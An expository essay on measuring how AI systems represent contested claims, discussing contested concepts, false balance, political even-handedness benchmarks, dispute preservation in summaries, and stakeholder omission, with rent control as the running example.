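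Sometimes people dispute the concept instead of the facts. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) imagines teams playing a game like skittles with no judges or points. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays best. Gallie thinks some real concepts work like this. They apply to a valued achievement with several parts, which people rank differently, and the achievement can change with circumstances in unpredictable ways. Each side also knows that others dispute its use of the word and partly understands their criteria. Good arguments can sustain such disputes indefinitely.

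Pennanen's *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts* lists art, democracy, social justice and Christianity as the concepts Gallie had in mind. The claim "Rent control is socially just" would therefore count as contested. One person gives most importance to the security of people who already have a home, and another to a fair chance for newcomers.

The standard objection is that the two sides may just be using one word for two concepts. Gallie answers that they share an exemplar, an original model that both accept and try to live up to. That is plausible for a religious tradition with a founder, but it is hard to say what the shared exemplar of social justice would be, and Pennanen doesn't claim to have solved the problem. An evaluator can still make some progress by replacing the disputed word with each side's definition. If the parties then agree, the claim was ambiguous, but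 if they keep arguing about which definition deserves the name, the concept is contested.

### The tests on hard cases

The tests give different results when applied to four difficult claims. (The political test applies only to moral questions.)

| Claim | Do people disagree? | Can reasonable people disagree on the evidence? | Do public values leave it open? | Is a concept in dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
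| Local rent limits have improved the supply of affordable housing (2012) | Yes | Hardly | Not applicable | No |
| Smoking causes lung cancer (1969) | Yes | No | Not applicable | No |
| Abortion is morally permissible | Yes | Depends on whose moral standards | Disputed | Partly |
| Continents move (1930) | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | No |

In 2012 the Clark Center asked its panel of leading American economists whether they agreed that local limits on rent increases, such as those in New York and San Francisco, had positively affected "the amount and quality of broadly affordable rental housing" over three decades. Of the 41 economists, 33 disagreed (13 of them strongly) and one agreed. The other seven were undecided, had no opinion or didn't answer.

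The public appears to lean heavily the other way. Redfin's *Roughly 4 in 5 U.S. Residents Believe There Should Be Caps* (2024) reports that 82% of the 1,802 people Ipsos surveyed for the property company said there should be limits on rent increases. According to GlobeSt (2024), 7% were opposed, and support was high among renters (86%), homeowners (78%), Democrats (86%) and Republicans (79%). Support was lower in a Massachusetts poll about a specific proposal, a possible ballot question that would cap most annual increases at 5%, with 56% in favor and 26% opposed (GBH, 2026).

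But the economists and the public answered different questions. The panel judged how past laws had affected the amount and quality of affordable housing, while the public said whether landlords should face limits. A person could agree with both majorities without contradiction. David Autor of MIT commented on the 2012 poll that rent control discourages the supply of rental units and that incumbent renters benefit. A voter who already rents might accept the first point and still support a cap because of the second. *National Rent Control*, from the university institute PERI, bases its case for a nationwide policy mainly on slower rent increases and tenants' ability to stay in their communities, neither of which the panel was asked about.

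People on both sides of the debate blur this distinction. Pinto and Peter (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cite the 2012 poll to support the claim that economists agree even modest rent controls "would not help middle-income Americans". The panel wasn't asked about middle-income Americans or modest controls. An assistant that told a user "economists say rent control is bad and the public disagrees" would make the same mistake. Much of the real dispute over the policy may be about whose interests come first.

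By 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men, the evidence was strong. Tobacco companies kept paying for research and publicity that made the question look open, and in 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that doubt was the company's product. Under the behavioural test, this tactic makes the claim count as contested, because companies can pay people to disagree. The epistemic test gives the right result only if the person applying it can judge the science. A simpler check is to recount opinion without anyone paid by an interested party. If the disagreement nearly disappears, someone probably manufactured it.

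However, a source's interest in a conclusion doesn't make its argument wrong. The think tank that published Kholodilin's review of rent control has a political position, but anyone can still check his count of the studies. Funding is a reason to examine a claim more closely and to count its backers separately.

People plainly disagree about abortion, and the epistemic test requires an evaluator to assess the moral arguments. Hand did this for another subject in a 2007 paper. He considered three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach the question as settled. An evaluator who treated abortion that way would have to defend a position in moral philosophy before scoring any answers. The political test doesn't help much, since whether abortion falls under basic rights is part of the dispute. Gallie's account fits only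 partly. People disagree about what makes something a person, but his first condition is that the concept credits someone with an achievement, and "person" doesn't. For scoring an AI system, the workable course is to record that both the public and moral philosophers are divided, and to give the main reasons on each side without judging who is right.

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move. He had matching fossils and coastlines but no convincing mechanism, and most geologists rejected the idea until evidence from the sea floor settled the question in the 1960s. A 1930 encyclopedia that stated flatly that continents don't move would have expressed false certainty. One that called continental drift a minority view with some good evidence and no accepted mechanism would have been right at the time, even though the idea later proved correct. Tillson makes a related point about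 Darwin's theory, which may have divided experts early on but was still knowledge. A claim can be contested within a community even when some of its members know the answer.

### False balance and due weight

An answer about a contested claim still has to give each side a weight, and equal weight is often wrong. The best-known evidence comes from newspapers. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) analysed 636 articles on global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it. Another 35% covered both but stressed the human contribution. Reporters could quote everyone accurately and still leave readers with a false picture of climate science, because giving both views equal attention didn't show how many scientists held each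 one.

Wikipedia has a rule meant to prevent this. An article should represent significant viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources. A view held by only a tiny minority usually gets no space outside an article about that view. Popularity with the general public or Wikipedia's editors doesn't count. The rule makes clear that prominence is measured among the writers of reliable sources, but much of the argument then shifts to which sources are reliable.

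Strict proportion also has problems. If a 300-word answer about the 2012 statement divided its words between the 33 economists who disagreed and the one who agreed, the dissenter would get about nine words, too few to explain any reason. A minority view is often less familiar and needs more explanation. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people need to hear dissenting views, because the dissenters may be right and because people come to repeat a true belief without understanding it when nobody challenges it. If every textbook had given Wegener space in proportion to his support, fewer young geologists might have thought about the fossils.

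A reasonable compromise is for the answer to give the minority view enough words to be understood and state plainly how few people hold it. An experiment in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) suggests that this only partly works. Participants saw how many members of a panel of economists took each side of an issue. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement than the numbers showed. So the answer should display the numbers prominently and shouldn't give a lone dissenter's comment the same form and position as the majority's.

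The weight each side is owed also depends on whose opinions are counted. Among the economists who took a side in 2012, 97% disagreed that rent limits had improved affordable housing. In the Redfin survey, 92% of those who took a side wanted caps, and in Massachusetts 68% did. The rent control debate involves more than one claim, so none of these figures is the correct weight for the whole debate. Economists are the better reference for how past laws affected supply, and researchers who have studied rent control would be better still. Expert opinion on the effects is only one input to whether a state should adopt a cap, and the voters who will live with the trade-off also have a claim to be counted.

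An answer can also treat the weight of opinion on one claim as if it settled another. According to GBH, Massachusetts governor Maura Healey cited "the studies" to explain her opposition to the cap. Studies can support a prediction about supply, but they can't settle the value judgement.

### What even-handedness tests measure

AI developers have begun to publish tests of political balance. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same request from opposite sides; for example, one might ask for an essay in favour of rent caps and the other for an essay against them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair were equally helpful and equally good, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model being tested refused.

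| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of its responses, and Claude Opus 4.1 in 46%. A model can therefore be almost perfectly even-handed across pairs of matching answers while most of its answers mention only one side. That is fine for a user who asked for a one-sided essay, but users see only one answer from each pair.

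OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) tests models on 100 topics, with five prompts for each that range from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each response for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than others, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal prompts biased the responses more than strongly worded conservative ones did. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT aren't about politics, so that figure is weak evidence of how often bias appears in political conversations.

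OpenAI's design comes closer to testing what a reader receives, since it scores single responses, including those to neutral questions. But its rules count one-sided coverage as a fault only where several legitimate views exist, and a language model grader determines where that is. The grader thus applies a version of Dearden's epistemic test, with all the difficulties that Dearden and Bertucio describe, and the score doesn't show how the grader reached its judgment.

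Symmetry between two sides doesn't show that either has its due weight. Suppose two models each write equally good essays for and against the 2012 statement about affordable housing. When asked a neutral question, the first model says that economists are evenly split, which is false because the economists on the panel disagreed with the statement by 33 to 1. The second says that nearly all of them disagreed. Both models get full marks on the paired essays, because that test doesn't compare answers with the distribution of opinion. A grader who used symmetry as the standard for neutral answers would prefer the first model's false answer.

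Using pairs also means choosing the two opposing positions in advance. A midpoint between American Democrats and Republicans may be well to one side of the debate in Spain. Even within one country, a pair about rent caps leaves out anyone who would prefer housing vouchers.

A model's default position does not show how wide a range of positions it will argue for. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, first with no assigned role and then in eight extreme political roles. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to rate the stance of each essay, then mapped how much of the political space each model would cover. Gemini 2.0 Flash was well to the left by default but covered 67.5% of the space, the most of any model. DeepSeek-R1 was near the centre by default and covered 1.3%. Judged by default position alone,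 DeepSeek-R1 would seem the more balanced of the two, although it would hardly argue for any other position.

### How supplied arguments move a model's stance

Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so the weight each side gets can depend on which pages the search returns. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured this effect on 107 issues from ProCon, which also supplied the debate questions for *DeepTRACE*. They reworded each question neutrally and made the model choose between two positions, first with no arguments, then with arguments from one side only, with a three-to-one mix, and with equal numbers from both sides. They tested five models on all the issues, and four more on only the ten where the first five disagreed most.

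When given no arguments, the models often took firm stances. In almost 39% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. Nearly all the models agreed on 26 issues, and they split sharply on 12. For example, every model except Claude Opus 4 consistently judged Ronald Reagan an effective president, while Claude Opus 4's answers were evenly divided. If models differ this much on the same neutral question, a model's stance is poor evidence of how opinion is distributed.

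Supplied arguments could overturn these stances. Llama 3.1 405B took the critical side on the effects of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, every time it was given only critical arguments. Adding one argument in favour cut that to 6.7%. Claude 3.5 Haiku was initially split evenly on whether to take down historic statues, but it followed one-sided arguments 100% of the time when they were in favour and 97.2% of the time when they were against.

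Such shifts aren't necessarily a fault, since a person who had read only one side might shift too. But they mean that an answer's balance may reflect the search results more than the field. If a search about rent control returns three pages from landlords' associations and one from a tenants' union, the model may weigh the evidence three to one in the landlords' favor. To give each side due weight, a system would need to assess how representative its sources are, and *MILLSTONE* doesn't test for that.

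Triedman and Shmatikov also combine the results into an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100. For each set of supplied arguments, the score counts how far the model's answers moved, but only if its majority stance flipped. This movement gets a weight of 3 if the arguments were evenly split, 2 if they were mixed three to one, and 1 if they were all on one side. The total is divided by 9, the sum of the weights over all five kinds of argument set. Suppose a model starts out 100% in favour, goes fully against whenever most of the arguments are against, and otherwise stays put. It seems fully responsive to the arguments, but it scores only (2 + 1) ÷ 9, or 33 out of 100. So the actual scores, which ran from about 5 to 11, shouldn't be read as percentages of an ideal. The score also gives the most weight to flips after evenly split arguments, which could be a sign of instability as much as of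 an open mind.

Claude Opus 4 often declined to pick a side, for instance in 37.8% of its answers on legal abortion and 83.3% on gun control. The refusals disappeared once the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones. So its reticence depended on the format of the prompt rather than on how contested the issue was. The test also forced a choice between A and B, so a model couldn't say that opinion is divided, which is often the best answer.

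ProCon's list of issues rests on something like the behavioural test. It covers employer vaccine mandates, whether golf is a sport and whether hosting the Olympics pays off for a city. Triedman and Shmatikov define their issues as matters of opinion with no objectively correct answer, but whether the Olympics pay off is at least partly a factual question. When models firmly agree, they could be biased on one issue and right about the evidence on another, and the list gives no way to tell which.

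### A label for each dispute

Evaluators could avoid many of these problems by attaching a short label to each claim before scoring any answers. No standard scheme exists, but one workable version records the type of dispute, the reference community, the distribution of opinion within that community, and the date.

| Claim | Type of dispute | Reference community | Distribution | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
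| Local rent limits have improved the supply of affordable housing | Factual | Leading US economists (Clark Center panel) | 1 agreed, 33 disagreed, 7 neither | 2012 |
| There should be limits on rent increases | Policy, mixing facts and values | US residents aged 18 to 65 | 82% for, 7% against | September 2024 |
| Massachusetts should cap most increases at 5% | Policy, mixing facts and values | Massachusetts residents | 56% for, 26% against, 17% neutral or unsure | February 2026 |
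| Catalonia's 2020 cap shrank the supply of rental homes | Factual | Research teams that studied the cap | One found a loss, one did not | 2023 |
| Rent control is socially just | Conceptual and moral | Not yet surveyed | Unknown | None |

Knowing the type of dispute helps the evaluator judge an answer, because a factual dispute calls for the evidence on each side and a conceptual one calls for the rival meanings. The evaluator can also compare labels across communities to see who is divided. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the philosopher Emily Robertson distinguishes disputes between experts and much of the public, disputes solely among experts, and cases of "maximum controversy". The Catalan claim seems to be disputed solely among experts, since few people outside the field have heard of it.

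The label on a contested claim should say how many hold each position wherever a count exists, because "most economists" could mean 55% or 97%. It should also say how many didn't take a side. When there are only two studies, as for Catalonia, the label should list their findings instead of giving a percentage, since "50% of studies" would suggest far more evidence than there is.

The date is there because disputes end and new ones start. Dearden's example was the far side of the moon, which people could reasonably argue about until spacecraft photographed it. The 2012 poll is 14 years old, and an evaluator would want to check it against the panel's later votes on a 5% cap and on New York's rent freeze. Those votes leaned the same way but concerned different policies.

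Even with labels, people still disagree about what is controversial. Some housing campaigners would reject the table's first row because they think a panel of prominent economists is the wrong community or "amount and quality" is the wrong question. The evaluator can then add a second row for the community the campaigners prefer and score the answer against each row. If the two scores differ a lot, the result depends on the choice of community, and the evaluator should publish both.

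## Contested-claim preservation

After an evaluator has labelled the disputes on a subject, contested-claim preservation measures the share of them that a system's answer still presents as disputes. The measure works differently in two settings.

When a system summarises supplied documents, the evaluator can check the summary against the disagreements among those documents. A summary of the two Catalan papers, for example, should report that they disagree about the supply of rental homes. Omitting that disagreement is a fault in the summary, because the system was given both papers. When a system answers from memory, the evaluator has to identify disputes from other sources, such as research reviews or polls of experts. If the answer omits a dispute, the evaluator can't tell from the answer alone whether the system never learned one side or learned both and gave only one.

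### Finding and grading the disputes

The evaluator extracts claims from the reference, pairs those on the same subject that can't both be true, and then groups the pairs by dispute. If three studies find that a cap reduced supply and two find that it didn't, they form six conflicting pairs but only one dispute. Counting pairs would give that dispute six times the weight of a dispute between two papers.

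The evaluator then looks for each dispute in the output and grades what happened to it. The Catalan dispute could appear in any of these forms:

| Grade | What the output says |
|---|---|
| Kept, with both sides and their standing | "One team found that the cap shrank the supply of rental homes. Another team studied the same policy and found no evidence of this." |
| Kept but tilted | "The cap shrank the supply of rental homes, although one study questions this." |
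| One side stated flatly | "The cap shrank the supply of rental homes." |
| Merged into a vague middle | "The cap may have slightly reduced the supply of rental homes." |
| Dropped | Nothing about supply |

A side's standing is how much support it has in the reference community. Here each side has the support of one team, so they should be treated equally. In the 2012 poll on rent limits and affordable housing, nearly all the economists were on one side, so an answer that said only "economists disagree" would overstate the minority's support.

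The error in the merged version is easy to miss because the sentence sounds careful, but neither team reported a slight reduction. A false certainty rate wouldn't catch the error either, because the claim is hedged. Omitting the dispute may do less harm than merging the findings or stating one side flatly, because a reader who has learned nothing about supply can still look it up and has no false impression to correct.

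### A worked score

Suppose the reference lists 10 disputes. A summary presents 8, and 5 of those match disputes in the reference. Preservation is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%.

The summary invented the other three. It might say, for example, that researchers are split on whether rent control lowers rents in the homes it covers, when most studies find that it does. The evaluator therefore also needs a precision figure, the share of presented disputes that are in the reference, which is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%. Without it, a system could get full marks for preservation by reporting a disagreement about every claim. (An "invented" dispute may also be a real one that the reference missed, so it's worth checking before counting it as an error.)

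The 50% hides some detail. Suppose the ten reference disputes received these grades:

| Kept | Tilted | Stated flatly | Merged | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The 50% figure counts the two tilted disputes as preserved. A stricter version, which requires the summary to represent each side's standing correctly, gives 30%. Another version leaves out the three dropped disputes and scores only the seven subjects the summary mentioned, which gives 5 ÷ 7, or 71%. This version is fairer to a short summary with no room for ten disputes, but a system could raise its score by avoiding difficult subjects. As with the false certainty rate, the evaluator should publish the counts.

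### Recalling two accounts from memory

ElephantBench is the largest recent test of answers from memory. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built it from web documents that developers' quality filters would normally remove from training data. A language model compared related documents and marked those that gave incompatible accounts of the same fact. Another model turned 4,127 of these conflicts into 8,254 candidate questions. After automated checks for independent support on both sides, human review and the removal of duplicates, 1,094 questions remained.

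The models answered without documents or web search. A language model classified recall as complete if an answer gave every reference account and no wrong one, partial if it gave only some of them, and failed otherwise. Its labels matched human annotators' labels on 90% to 93% of the answers from four leading models.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
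| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Kimi K3 had the best result of the 32 models, but its lead is too small to mean much. The 1,094 questions come from only 402 underlying conflicts, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly five points.

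The leading models almost always recalled at least one account, so their main failure was leaving out the other. Increasing model size helped less with this omission. The share of failed answers was 73 percentage points lower for the largest Qwen3.5 model than for the smallest, but more than half of that drop was matched by an increase in partial answers.

Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a large web corpus supported each account. Models failed less often but gave more partial answers when more documents supported the more common account. They gave complete answers more often when more documents supported the rarer account, by about 15 points for each standard deviation increase. These are correlations, and the corpus is only a stand-in for each model's undisclosed training data, but they suggest that a model is more likely to leave out a minority account when few people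 have written about it.

Missing knowledge explains only some of the omissions. Turning on extended reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's complete recall by 14 points, so the model had learned some of the accounts it otherwise left out. The test also helped the models by instructing them to state every value they recalled from reputable sources and to mention that the sources disagree. People rarely add such instructions, so ordinary answers would probably do worse.

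### Are two recorded dates a dispute?

One ElephantBench question asks what birth date was reported for Mother Teresa. The reference answers are 26 August 1910, from the film database IMDb, and 27 August 1910, from a quotations website. Of the 32 models, 18 gave both dates, 13 gave only one, and 1 failed.

The complete answers usually explained that Mother Teresa was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th, and that she regarded the day of her baptism as her true birthday. Biographers agree on the date, so the claim isn't contested. The benchmark still counts a model's recall as partial when it answers "26 August 1910", although that date is correct.

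Many other items have the same weakness. Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the conflicts by cause, and it attributed 459 questions to differences in scope or definition and 291 to changes over time or unclear event boundaries. In those cases, which make up 69% of the benchmark, both accounts can often be right once the question is worded precisely. The model attributed another 258 questions to direct conflicts between reports, and some of those conflicts are plain errors. For example, the published data includes a question about Barack Obama's birthplace with both Honolulu and Mombasa as reference answers, so a model that answers only "Honolulu" loses credit for correctly omitting a false claim.

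Most models recalled both versions of two real disagreements among the paper's examples. Of the 32 models, 30 gave both the low and high estimates of the 1918 influenza pandemic's death toll, 50 million and over 100 million, and 23 gave both positions on whether the Little Ice Age was global or regional. No model recalled both reported prices of the Freedom 251, a cheap phone. The researchers picked these examples, and a few examples can't establish a pattern. Famous disputes are also easier to remember. But the examples are a reason not to read the best model's 52.4% as the share of serious disputes it preserves. ElephantBench measures whether a model can recall more than one recorded version of a fact, which it needs to do before it can report a dispute from memory.

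An answer can also achieve complete recall without conveying how experts regard each account. An answer that gives two accounts equal weight gets the same credit as one that explains why historians prefer the first.

### Why factual consistency misses the loss

A summary can be consistent with its sources and still leave out a dispute between them. To check factual consistency, an evaluator looks for support in the sources for each sentence of the output. "The cap shrank the supply of rental homes" passes because one of the two Catalan papers supports it. To check preservation, the evaluator has to start from the disagreements in the sources and look for them in the output.

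*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of check to systems that answer from search results. It uses 458 questions, with an average of about nine results each. Two annotators independently labelled how the results for each question related to one another and resolved their disagreements by discussion, and a third reviewed the labels. The paper then defines how a system should respond under each label. If the sources don't conflict, the system should answer directly. If they give compatible partial answers, it should combine them without presenting them as opposing views. It should prefer current information to outdated information and ignore false information. It should set out opposing sides neutrally only if the sources hold conflicting opinions or report conflicting findings.

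The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, responded as intended. In the two-step version, the model first identified the type of conflict and then wrote its answer. The last column shows the results when the researchers supplied the correct type.

| Relation between the sources | Questions | Ordinary prompt | Two-step prompt | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
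| No conflict | 161 | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Compatible partial answers | 115 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 67 | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With the ordinary prompt, the model handled only 36.2% of the real disputes properly, even though the sources supported 96.2% of its factual sentences across all the questions. In the failures Cattan and colleagues examined, models either gave one view or gave several with a strong bias towards one. When asked where the hot dog originated, one system described how the Chicago-style hot dog arose during the Great Depression and cited a source for each sentence. It didn't mention that historians debate the origin or that Frankfurt and Vienna both claim it.

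The models also hedged when the sources agreed, which can suggest a dispute where none exists. A third prompt, which gave the model the list of conflict types and had it classify and answer in one step, nearly doubled the success rate on real disputes to 69.8%. But it lowered the rate on questions without a conflict from 78.4% to 71.0%. An evaluator who measured only whether disputes were preserved would have recorded a large improvement and missed the decline.

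Newer models have since replaced these, and the grading was done by a language model, whose grades matched human judgements in 89 of 100 sampled cases. The standard for real disputes also calls for a neutral summary even when the evidence strongly favours one side, which risks false balance.

### Merging opinions before writing

If language models smooth over disagreement while they write, one remedy is to combine the opinions beforehand. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. A language model first reduced each review to a list of verdicts on up to seven aspects, such as plot, script and pacing. A procedure called belief merging then chose the set of verdicts with the smallest total distance from the individual critics' lists. A language model wrote the summary only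 after this step.

GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on several criteria, including "contrast preservation", which is whether the summary explicitly states the disagreements between critics. In the first column below, each model combined the reviews directly. In the second, it applied the same writing method to the merged verdicts.

| Model | Contrast, from the reviews | Contrast, from merged verdicts |
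|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | 1.18 | 6.55 |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.25 | 6.77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.35 |

The two LLaMA models improved a lot, the Qwen models hardly changed and GPT-5 got worse. Aghaebe and colleagues reasonably conclude that merging first makes results more stable across models. But the gains may be due less to how the models handle disagreement than to the smaller task. The LLaMA models often produced incomplete or broken summaries when they had to handle all the reviews at once, and a short list of verdicts is much easier to turn into a paragraph.

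The merging step can also discard a dispute. Suppose six critics like a film's script and four don't. The verdict "good script" conflicts with four critics and "bad script" with six, so "good script" has the smallest total distance. If the procedure adds up the distances, this is a majority vote on each aspect, although Aghaebe and colleagues present belief merging as an alternative to majority voting. A tie would still produce a mixed verdict. To preserve the 6–4 split, the procedure would need to pass the counts to the model along with the winning verdict.

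The average scores should also be read with caution because only about 40% of the films had openly opposed verdicts on any aspect, so many had little disagreement to preserve. The researchers checked the scores against summaries for 50 films and found similar patterns, but they did the checking themselves and chose films on which the methods had clearly differed. Another of their criteria, how accurately a summary reflects the prevalence of each opinion, is worth adopting because it measures standing directly.

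### Conclusions that lose their limits

Summaries can also distort a disagreement by broadening the claims on each side. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the limits on whom it covers ("participants who took the drug" becomes "the drug"), changing a result from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

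Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained at least one such broad conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts usually contained more:

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. In one example, an abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for these patients, leaving out the dose, the duration and the comparison.

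Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The experts were writing for other doctors, so they may have been more careful than a typical press office.

The coding is strict enough that changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as widening a conclusion, though many readers would hardly notice the difference. The researchers checked only whether a conclusion went beyond the text, not whether the broader conclusion was justified. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment, and newer models have replaced those it tested. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up, suggests one reason for the pattern. Two leading models interpreted unqualified statements such as "the drug helps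 patients" more broadly than the scientists who write them may intend.

None of this directly measures whether disputes are lost, but overgeneralized claims can create false disputes. The finding that San Francisco lost rental homes under rent control is compatible with one Catalan team's finding of no loss, because the two concern different places and laws. If a summary omits those details, the findings become "rent control reduces supply" and "rent control does not reduce supply", which contradict each other. An evaluator should therefore extract claims from the original papers, because a reference built from summaries could contain disputes that don't exist in the research.

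### Loss over several steps

A chatbot may write a research report by summarizing each page it finds, combining the summaries, and then shortening the draft for the user. Suppose each of these three steps keeps 80% of the disputes it receives. The final report would then include about half of the disputes in the original pages (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). If each step kept only 73%, the rate that Gemini 2.5 Flash reached on real disputes with the two-step prompt, the report would include about 39%.

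The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, which they may not be. If the same fifth of the disputes is vulnerable at every step, such as those that rest on one obscure paper, the first step removes them all and 80% survive. If each step removes a different fifth of the original disputes, only 40% survive. Weakening a dispute at one step can also make its loss at the next more likely. For example, a first summary might reduce a rival finding to "although one study questions this", and a later, shorter summary will probably drop that clause first.

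Testing each step against its own input would hide most of this, because every step would score 80%. The evaluator has to compare the final report with the original pages.

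## Stakeholder omission

To measure stakeholder omission, the evaluator lists the people with a stake in the question, or the positions they hold, and checks which of them a reader would learn about from the output. Measuring contested-claim preservation starts from a list of disputes instead. An output can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the rent-control assistant had reported the Catalan dispute perfectly, its answer would still have left out people looking for a home.

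### Groups, positions and reasons

An output can omit a group, a position or the reasons for a position. Each of the first three sentences below, about a proposed rent cap, leaves out something different.

| Sentence | Group | Position | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small landlords have a stake in the cap." | Named | Missing | Missing |
| "Some people oppose the cap." | Missing | Given | Missing |
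| "Small landlords oppose the cap." | Named | Given | Missing |
| "Some small landlords oppose the cap because their repair bills rise faster than the rents it would allow." | Named | Given | Given |

A scorer that searches only for group names would pass the first sentence, even though a reader learns nothing from it about what small landlords want.

The third sentence has a different fault because it treats small landlords as if they all agreed, which groups rarely do. In the Redfin survey, 86% of renters said there should be limits on rent increases, so "renters want limits" leaves out about one renter in seven. In their survey of research on representing disagreement, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) accept using demographic labels to define a population and check results against it, but warn against assuming that a label comes with one standard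 viewpoint.

Reasons matter because they determine what would change someone's mind. One tenant may oppose a rent cap because she expects her landlord to stop making repairs, and another because he thinks the state shouldn't set prices. A law that also required repairs might satisfy the first tenant but not the second. The people drafting the law can't learn this from a summary that records only "two tenants opposed".

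### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani give two formulas for comparing the positions in an output with those in a reference. Omission follows from the first.

Coverage = reference positions that appear in the output ÷ all reference positions

Validity = output positions that belong to the reference ÷ all output positions

Omission = 1 − coverage

Suppose the reference lists five positions on the cap and an answer presents three. Two match the reference, and nobody in the reference holds the third. Coverage is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, so omission is 60%. Validity is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Validity corresponds to the precision figure for disputes, and it falls if a system lists every position it can generate. The evaluator also has to merge paraphrases so that an answer doesn't gain credit for repeating a position.

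One of the two scores can be high while the other is low. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured a similar pair on creative tasks such as thinking up uses for a rope and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and counted two texts as a match if the lists were close. Across the three tasks, 94% to 98% of the outputs from five fairly small models fell within the range of human responses. But the models matched only 35% to 47% of those human responses, while a second human sample of the same size matched about 89%.

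Making the models' word choices more random raised coverage but lowered validity. On the task about everyday objects, coverage rose from 21% to 50%, while the share of outputs within the human range fell from 97% to 92%. These figures don't measure stakeholder omission, because overlooking a use for a rope harms nobody. They do show that a model's answers can fall almost entirely within the range of what people say and still miss most of that range.

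### How much each position counts

Suppose 50% of people hold position A on a rent cap, 25% hold B, 15% hold C, 7% hold D and 3% hold E. An evaluator can count the five positions equally or weight each by the share of people who hold it.

| Positions in the output | Omission, equal weights | Omission, weighted by support |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 25% |
| A only | 80% | 50% |
| C, D and E | 40% | 75% |

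If three quarters of people hold position A or B and the rest hold C, D or E, an output that includes only A and B leaves out three of the five positions but only a quarter of the people. It scores worse than an output that includes only C, D and E when every position has equal weight, but much better when positions are weighted by how many people hold them.

Weighting positions by support suits a summary of public opinion, where leaving out half the population is a bigger error than leaving out 3%. Equal weights are more suitable when looking for objections before a decision, because a position's support can be a poor guide to its importance. Position E, for example, has 3% support, but it might come from wheelchair users who have noticed that the cap would discourage landlords from fitting ramps.

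A third option is to weight positions by how much their holders stand to gain or lose. This would give more weight to a tenant facing eviction than to a homeowner with a mild opinion. But the evaluator has to put a number on each group's stake, and people who disagree about rent control will probably disagree about those numbers too.

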